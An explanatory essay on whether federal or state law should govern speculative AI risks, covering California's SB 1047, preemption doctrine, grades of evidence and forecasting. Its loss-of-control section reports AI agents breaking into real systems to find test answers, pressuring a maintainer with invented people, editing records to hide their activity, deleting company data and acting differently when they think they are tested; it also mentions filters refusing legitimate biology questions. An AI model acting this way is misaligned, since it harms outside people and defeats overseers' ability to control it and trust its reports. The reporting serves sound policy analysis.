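# Should speculative AI risks be regulated by federal or by state law?

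## The two questions and how they became entangled

The U.S. Congress and state legislatures can both regulate artificial intelligence, and since 2024 they have disputed which should write the rules for the most capable systems. Much of the dispute concerns speculative risks, which are possible harms that have not occurred at the scale feared and whose probability nobody can estimate from past frequencies. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or an autonomous system might escape its developer's control. Some AI risks are more speculative than others, and a risk can stop being speculative as evidence arrives.

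Deciding how to respond to a speculative AI risk involves two questions: whether the risk justifies a legal rule at all and, if it does, whether Congress or a state should make the rule. An objection to a state or federal bill concerns the first question if it would apply just as well to the same text at the other level of government, and the second if it would not.

All four combinations of answers have adherents. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker thinks a rule is justified and that states should write it because Congress has been unwilling to, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, also wants rules, but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government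 and matters such as deepfakes and fraud to the states. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, found the evidence too weak to justify a restrictive law and thought states should defer to the federal government in any case.

The fourth corner (no such rule yet, but a state may act) has the fewest supporters. California Governor Gavin Newsom came nearest to it when he vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024 while insisting that his state had a role. Mark Surman, president of the open-source software organization Mozilla, opposed the same bill but told Roll Call that he thought California could lead on AI regulation (*Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, 2024). Neither man said that a rule could never be justified.

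Some people also prefer one level of government but accept the other as a fallback. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government, but he has written a state bill on it and plans to reintroduce it. Others want both levels to regulate. A coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed asks the Senate to set binding federal standards and leave states free to go further.

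### State power, federal power and preemption

States start with broader authority to legislate than Congress. Their "police power" is a general authority to pass laws for the health, safety and welfare of their people. A state can license barbers or regulate chatbots without finding a clause of the US Constitution that permits it. Congress does need such a clause, although its power over interstate commerce easily covers companies that sell AI models nationwide. When valid federal and state laws conflict, the federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. This displacement of state law is called preemption.

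Preemption comes in three forms. In express preemption, Congress says in the statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, so no state can cap the fare from Chicago to Denver. Conflict preemption applies, even without such a clause, when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Federal rules require a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name original. When patients sued under state law because a generic's label lacked a stronger warning, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the manufacturer could not satisfy both duties, and the state claims failed. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves states no room to add their own rules. In 1973 the Court struck down Burbank, California's curfew on night-time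 jet takeoffs because federal law already regulated aircraft noise that thoroughly.

Preemption also varies in how much state law it leaves in force. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum, which displaces weaker state rules but not stronger ones. The minimum wage works this way. Employers must pay at least the federal rate, and many states require more. Ceiling preemption sets a federal rule that states may not exceed. For example, federal law prescribes the health warnings on cigarette packs, and states may not add their own. Only a ceiling gives companies one set of rules for the whole country, which is why the choice between the two provokes so much lobbying.

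A president cannot preempt state law merely by announcing it. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order partly supports his view, because it has government lawyers ask courts to strike down state laws.

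Congress has more power here, though some state lawmakers have argued that even Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate. In 2025 the House's budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. California Assembly Democrats' *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) describes a bipartisan letter suggesting that the moratorium might violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The letter relied on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order states to refrain from making law.

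That argument is weaker than it first appears. In the same opinion, the Court approved the airline statute because, regardless of its wording, it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of state price rules. Congress could try to draft an AI moratorium as a similar right for developers. No court has had to decide whether that would work, because the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

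### What SB 1047 would have required

California's Senate Bill 1047, which state Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in early 2024, joined the two questions. It applied to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Because "most advanced" is hard to enforce, legislators instead set a threshold for the number of elementary calculations used to train a model, usually 10^26. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used that figure and added a second condition, that the computing cost more than $100 million. The smallest computing cluster that the bill regulated could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, and at that rate would reach the threshold in about eleven and a half days.

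The bill targeted "critical harm," which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a lightly supervised model whose conduct would be a serious crime if a person did the same. It included other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

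Before training a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the protocol. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, it would have to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

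Most of these were process rules, which govern how developers work and what they document or disclose. The bill also contained a substantive rule, which governs what developers may do. It barred anyone from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the model's computing cost, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, those penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations updating the computing threshold.

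Under one short section, the bill would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law." This added little legally, because the Supremacy Clause has that effect anyway, but it shows that the drafters expected Congress might one day take over regulation.

Supporters thought the bill was modest. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it did not create a licensing regime.

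### Objections about evidence

Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little scientific support for the claim that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but said discrimination and misinformation were already doing damage. She also argued that the standards and evaluations the bill relied on were too immature for a developer to confirm whether its model could cause a critical harm. This second objection would hold even if the danger were certain, because it concerns whether anyone could measure compliance.

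By the test above, both are objections to the rule, because a federal SB 1047 would have rested on the same studies and unfinished standards. Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere, or decline to release models in California, depends more on the level of government, since a firm can leave a state's market more easily than the national one. Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, repeated the evidence objection in a letter to Newsom on August 15. Roll Call quoted their complaint that the bill was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks."

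Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, denied that the bill was about existential risk and pointed instead to new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banking system. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models. On standards, he cited draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and argued that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never legislate.

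Wiener had the stronger argument about the word "existential," because a bill whose harm threshold starts at $500 million covers more than human extinction. His argument about the likelihood of a mass-casualty attack was weaker. He could show that experts and developers were worried and that models were improving at relevant tasks, which is some evidence, but neither he nor anyone else had a record of such attacks.

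Some critics accepted that there might be a danger but objected to the bill's design. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Surman feared that a developer who had tested a model properly could be liable after someone else modified it, which would discourage companies from releasing models openly. Lofgren shared that worry and added that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off. That last objection does not fit the bill as passed, which limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controlled. All these complaints, too, would apply to the same bill in Congress.

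### Objections about level

On August 21 the second question became central. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported the intent behind some of his bill's provisions but opposed the bill because it believed the federal government should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that weapons risks are national security matters and that the expertise to handle them is in federal agencies. He argued that states competing for the same few specialists would dilute that expertise, and that decisions about openly released models also involve export controls and investment rules, which states do not run. He saw a role for states in narrower subjects such as hiring bias and deepfakes, and in helping to build data centers and power plants.

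These arguments really are about which level of government should regulate, and they would disappear if Congress took up the same text. But Kwon's letter endorsed three federal bills that, as he described them, would instead give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute (the Commerce Department office that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), widen access to research resources and strengthen AI education. None placed a safety duty on developers, so a state that left the matter to Congress in August 2024 would have been deferring to very little federal regulation.

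In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), Wiener agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this" but doubted that it would. He argued that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law. He also claimed that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. This was a slight overstatement, because Kwon had objected to enforcement by the attorney general and the new board, though not to the duties themselves.

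Wiener's answer works only for someone who already accepts that a rule is needed. Congress's inaction gives such a person a reason not to rely on Congress to pass one, but it doesn't show whether the danger warrants a law. Wiener had to establish that separately.

Lofgren and Eshoo had combined the two objections in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly two days before OpenAI wrote. They said the bill lacked an evidentiary basis and that the federal interest was substantial enough for states to defer. They did not argue that states should always defer, and recalled defending California's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions against preemption. Their most specific argument for federal regulation was that a model restricted in California could appear openly in another state and return over the internet.

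The letter's two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the evidence could not support a restrictive state law, it could not support the same law at the federal level either, so California had no such federal law to wait for. Lofgren and Eshoo did suggest a different federal measure, controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) made both arguments in one sentence, calling the requirements "premature" and a duplication of federal efforts.

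### The veto

The bill reached Newsom after a 29–9 vote in the state Senate (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). He vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computation would miss smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted a framework based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

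Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could regulate these risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act, and he rejected the view that the state had no part in regulating AI's national security implications. He also took the risks seriously, writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced on the same day that he had ordered state agencies to expand their assessments of potential catastrophic events. He opened his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but the text does not show how much their possible departure influenced him.

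The veto suited both Newsom and Lofgren, although his complaint about small models points toward a broader law and her complaint about evidence points toward a narrower one or none. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), she praised the veto, said that any framework should rest on empirical data, and in the next sentence said the issue belonged at the federal level. Newsom had agreed with her about the data but had just put in writing that he disagreed about the level of government.

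### The position in December 2026

Three states now have frontier AI laws. California passed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, in September 2025, New York followed that December, and Illinois did so in July 2026 (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). Congress has passed no frontier statute. The White House has worked against at least one state bill, telling Utah's Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's proposal (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). None of the three serious federal proposals would preempt stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), though the original July version of one, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Democrats have won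 a majority of governorships and will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

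## Grading the evidence for a harm that has not happened

In the argument over SB 1047, Lofgren asked for scientific evidence and Wiener cited the worries of experts and developers. Such disputes are easier to settle with a scale that ranks evidence by how directly it bears on the harm. The scale below has five grades, strongest first, and uses a dam as its example because its failure is easy to picture.

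| Grade | What counts | For a dam |
|---|---|---|
| Observed harm | The feared kind of event has already hurt people or property, perhaps on a smaller scale | A similar dam bursts and floods a village |
| Incident or near miss | Something dangerous happened in the real world, but luck or somebody's intervention kept the damage small | The dam leaks and engineers drain the reservoir in time |
| Test result | A system showed the ability or the conduct in an experiment | A scale model of the dam cracks in a laboratory |
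| Expert forecast | Informed people put a probability on the harm | Engineers estimate a 1 in 200 chance of failure this century |
| Theoretical argument | Someone reasons from general premises to the harm | A geologist argues that the rock underneath would slip in an earthquake |

A grade describes the evidence for a harm, not how likely the harm is. The geologist may still be right, and the laboratory may have used bad concrete. The same kind of harm can also have different grades at different scales. This matters because the frontier AI laws are mostly about catastrophic risk, which they define as roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent breaks into one company's servers, that harm has been observed, but the break-in does not show that the agent could black out a region.

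Since 2024 the evidence on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control has improved, but much more for some than for others.

### Cyberattacks

Small AI-assisted attacks now belong in the top grade. Philip Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical in 2025, while its 2026 edition described real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level actors. No AI-run attack has shut down a power grid or a banking system, the examples Wiener gave. The evidence for harm on that scale is mainly from tests.

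The most discussed tests are of Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and gave only to selected organizations to secure their software. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In June, before any of the incidents described below became public, the US government took such results seriously enough to briefly put export controls on a later model, Mythos 5, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

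*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In the first, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the second, it had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

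The simulated network was an easy target, though, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but would not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and exploiting it. On Epoch AI's index of about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics saw no such jump because they looked at results for an earlier internal version, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

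The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The model may explain the increase, but so may the money spent on the search. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to it, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

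The evidence moved up a grade in July. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals weakened, when the models left the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already caught and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing its source. OpenAI (2026) described the episode as unprecedented and concluded that the theoretical capabilities "do apply in real-world settings."

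That conclusion is fair but limited. In April, AISI could not say whether a model could get into a defended network. In this case, models got into the network of a company with its own security team, although the team caught them. The breach is good evidence that AI agents can break into a real company, but much weaker evidence that they could keep an electric grid down while its operators fought back. Two independent research firms checked part of the account and published technical reports alongside OpenAI's own in August, although OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

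### Biological weapons

Here the public evidence is thinner, and most of it comes from developers. It consists largely of uplift trials, in which researchers give one group access to a model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how well the groups do at tasks that resemble steps toward a weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic that his company had seen "concerning results" in such trials and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

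Amodei was defending his company's safety record, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But Anthropic's caution also loses it business. By his account, its filters reject so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise looser ones. A company that accepts such losses probably believes its own results. However, he gave no figures that would let a reader judge whether those results are right.

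The blocked attempts also suggest only that somebody may have wanted a weapon, not that the person could have made one, with or without a model's help. There is some reason to doubt that they could. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it killed nobody when it tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin. The anthrax letters of 2001, however, killed five people in the United States. An uplift trial tries to estimate how much closer a model would have brought a group like Aum to a working weapon, but it can measure that only for the steps it includes.

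The evidence for this harm consists of poorly documented test results. Anthropic rates the risk as low. It raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons in August 2026, after disclosing that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its filtering, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026). But it did so because of a discovery about its own defenses, not because of new evidence about what terrorists can do.

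### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. The first part of this happened several times in 2026.

In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took part in 43 runs, so it took unauthorized actions in about one run in five. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity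 to look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had made this easier by leaving internet access on and the developers' safeguards off. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. But some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

AISI's researchers replayed the scenario to test whether the model attacked because it thought the whole thing was an exercise. They repeatedly edited its record of events to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, add that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would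 harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prone to this behaviour. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, Kumari reports.

Anthropic had already misjudged some related cases. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gotten into real outside systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It said these were closer to operational failures, since the models kept stating in their reasoning that everything was simulated. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it withdrew that interpretation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the record with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence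 was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The damage was small, but in one incident a model deleted records at a real company.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, newer models acted in seriously harmful ways about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

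Anthropic's four incidents gave it some reassurance about the feared harm because no model concealed evidence or coordinated with other agents. The AISI incident, which Anthropic's assessment did not cover, weakens that reassurance. One agent concealed evidence, and one left public messages offering to work with other agents, some of which later used what it had left behind. But these agents were still trying to solve the puzzle AISI had set them, and AISI ended every run within about an hour of the alarm. AISI (2026) argues that such failures matter outside testing because people increasingly leave models to work on long tasks unsupervised. That is a good reason to expect more incidents, but it doesn't show that they will be impossible to stop.

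Outside assessments of the larger danger depend heavily on what developers disclose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that behave in ways their developers did not intend) as "low," up from "very low" in an earlier edition. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do worse, not because of the safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

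METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It covered the danger that models will automate AI research and so speed up progress beyond what people can oversee. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A finding of low risk that depends on models' limited abilities no longer applies once models exceed those limits.

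The evidence for disobedient AI agents includes real incidents and repeatable tests, but the evidence for an AI system that people cannot stop is limited to theoretical arguments and forecasts.

### What forecasts can add

The forecast politicians hear most often is of human extinction caused by AI. Extinction is far more extreme than any harm in the frontier laws, but the dispute over whether anyone can forecast it is also relevant to smaller catastrophes.

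The most careful attempt remains a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with forecasting training and strong track records) gave probabilities and tried to persuade one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. These figures are out of date, since they came before every model and incident described above.

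In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these probability estimates. They start from the principle that a state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster must therefore be able to justify any estimate that guides policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only a few ways to do that.

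One way to estimate the probability of a harm is to count similar cases. An insurer can price a driver's risk because it has records of thousands of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

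A reliable theory could take the place of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No similar estimate exists for AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and how governments respond to them, and both are unknown.

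That leaves personal judgment, which people might still trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record cannot show whether a forecaster's estimates for rare events are accurate. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. How many forecasts would it take for their scores to show that F is more accurate?

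Let ε be G's floor, the lowest probability it gives, here 0.01. F and G differ only on events whose true probability is below ε, which are a fraction ε of all events. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and under it F's average advantage on those events is of order ε. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and under it the advantage is of order ε². Averaged over all events, these advantages are about ε² and ε³, or 0.0001 and 0.000001.

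Luck affects the scores much more than F's advantage does. It gives them a variance of about 0.1 per event, so the average over N events has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). Detecting F's advantage therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. If ε is 0.01, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

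The example makes it somewhat too hard to tell F and G apart, because they predict different events and so have separate luck. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. But no one will answer 100,000 questions whose outcomes become known, so someone can still be excellent at predicting elections and exaggerate the probability of rare disasters a thousandfold without anybody finding out.

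Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the errors tend to be overestimates. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. The logarithmic score also encourages overestimates, because it penalizes a forecast of zero infinitely if the event occurs but barely penalizes one that is somewhat too high.

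Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers are still making forecasts. Calling a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" is an estimate, in words that readers interpret differently. Using numbers can also help people notice when their beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million and a very disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 percent. If that attack happened, the sceptic could consistently raise the first estimate to one in 10,000 at most, since the chance of both events cannot exceed the chance of extinction alone. A sceptic who would find the attack more alarming than that must have got one of the two original estimates wrong.

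They also point to forecasts that helped when commentary did not. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, the crowd gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34 percent chance in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on February 11, 2022, while newspapers were still printing articles that confidently predicted either outcome. The invasion began on February 24. This is a fair defense of forecasting in general, but wars have a long history to learn from, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasts are useful in geopolitics.

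A reader made a more damaging reply in the comments under their essay, asking whether uncertainty doesn't count against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast with no reference class, tested theory or track record behind it. If nobody can justify an estimate of 3 percent, the same is true of a confident 0.001 percent. They partly answer this in a footnote, where they say that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This may well be right as a political principle, but it doesn't help us estimate the risk. Even if we knew the probability, we would still have to decide what a government should do about it.

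According to another comment, both camps face the difficulty that AI risk has no baseline that excludes human efforts to prevent harm. The chance of an asteroid strike has a clear meaning if we leave out efforts to deflect it. We can't separate AI from efforts to control it in the same way, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1 percent may think the technology is fairly safe, or may think it is terribly dangerous but expect governments to intervene. Legislators deciding whether to intervene need to know which of these the forecaster means.

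Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about extinction. A law should not depend on whether the estimated probability is 3 percent or 0.38 percent, and averaging many guesses in a survey doesn't make them measurements. Their argument is much weaker for the harms that the frontier laws cover. Small cyberattacks are frequent, and predictions about them over the next two years can soon be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favor forecasting nearer milestones, if the events are worth predicting. As an example of a poor question, they cite one on Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast stood at 96 percent because the question defined intelligence by exam results. A legislature would learn more from a forecast of whether an AI-enabled attack will cut off electricity to a million Americans before 2029.

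### Misreading the grades

The fact that nothing terrible has happened is some evidence that a risk is small, but less than it seems. People who are sure that a risk is small often cite it, as sceptics did when Anthropic described Mythos Preview as dangerous. Epoch AI recalls them pointing out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on many benchmarks and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. If a catastrophe had the same chance of occurring every year, three years without one would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only an annual chance above 63 percent. Ten years would rule out anything above 26 percent. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because they assume that the systems stay the same, and a year without a catastrophe in 2024 is little evidence about models that did not exist until 2026.

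The reason no harm occurred also matters. Mythos Preview went only to selected organizations, so its clean record doesn't show what would have happened after a general release. In the July incident, a careful volunteer stopped the malicious code, and AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A near miss should raise one's estimate of the danger, even though it is recorded as causing no harm.

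People who are sure that a risk is large tend to treat test results as if they came from real-world use. Taking over an undefended simulated network is weaker evidence of danger than taking over a bank's network, and a test with the safeguards off shows what a model can do, which may differ from what the public version will do. Anyone planning to quote such a result in a hearing would do well to find out who was defending the target, whether the safeguards were on, and which version of the model was tested.

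Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave, and its risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than its researchers believe. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. It may also behave worse if it thinks nothing is at stake, which is why some people dismiss bad conduct in simulations altogether, though Järviniemi and colleagues advise against doing so. Mythos 5's reasoning also described the real maintainer as simulated, so a model's stated belief that it is in a simulation is a poor guide to whether it would stop in real life.

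Finally, several documents about one event can look like several pieces of evidence. AISI, Anthropic and several newspapers have all written about Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project, so a bill's sponsor could cite half a dozen documents about it. They all describe one evaluation at one institute over four days in July. The breach of Hugging Face is a separate event, and Anthropic's four incidents add more, although the same outside contractor built all four evaluations in which they occurred. None of these events involved biology, so they add no evidence about biological weapons.

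## Testing whether the risk justifies any rule

A legislator who knows how strong the evidence is must still decide whether it justifies a rule. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed several ways to decide this when nobody knows the probability of the harm. These methods often conflict on expensive rules, but much less on cheap ones.

### Expected costs and benefits

The simplest method compares the cost of a rule with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let p be the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year without the rule, L the loss if it does, and r the share of that probability that the rule removes. The rule then prevents an expected loss of p × r × L a year. If it costs C a year, it is worth having when

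p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Using it requires deciding only whether p is above or below that value, not estimating p exactly.

If the loss consists of deaths, L needs a dollar figure. US agencies use the "value of a statistical life," which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). By this measure, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $14.2 trillion, not counting property damage.

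Suppose an AI disaster would kill a million people and a rule would reduce its probability by a tenth. If the rule costs $1 billion a year, it breaks even when the annual probability of disaster is about 1 in 1,420, or 0.7 percent over ten years. If it costs $100 billion a year, it breaks even at about 1 in 14, or about 52 percent over ten years. So anyone who supports the expensive rule on these grounds must think such a disaster is about as likely as not within a decade, but someone who is 99 percent sure it won't happen could still support the cheaper one.

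This is why legislators who disagree about p can still agree on a cheap rule. If one puts the risk at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 1,000, both should vote for the $1 billion rule and against the $100 billion one. Their disagreement would matter only for a rule with a cost in between, such as a $10 billion rule, which breaks even at 1 in 142.

The answer depends just as heavily on r, as these break-even probabilities for a million deaths show:

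| Share of the risk removed | Rule costing $100 million a year | Rule costing $1 billion a year | Rule costing $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,420 | 1 in 142 | 1 in 1.4 |
| 10% | 1 in 14,200 | 1 in 1,420 | 1 in 14 |
| 50% | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 71 |

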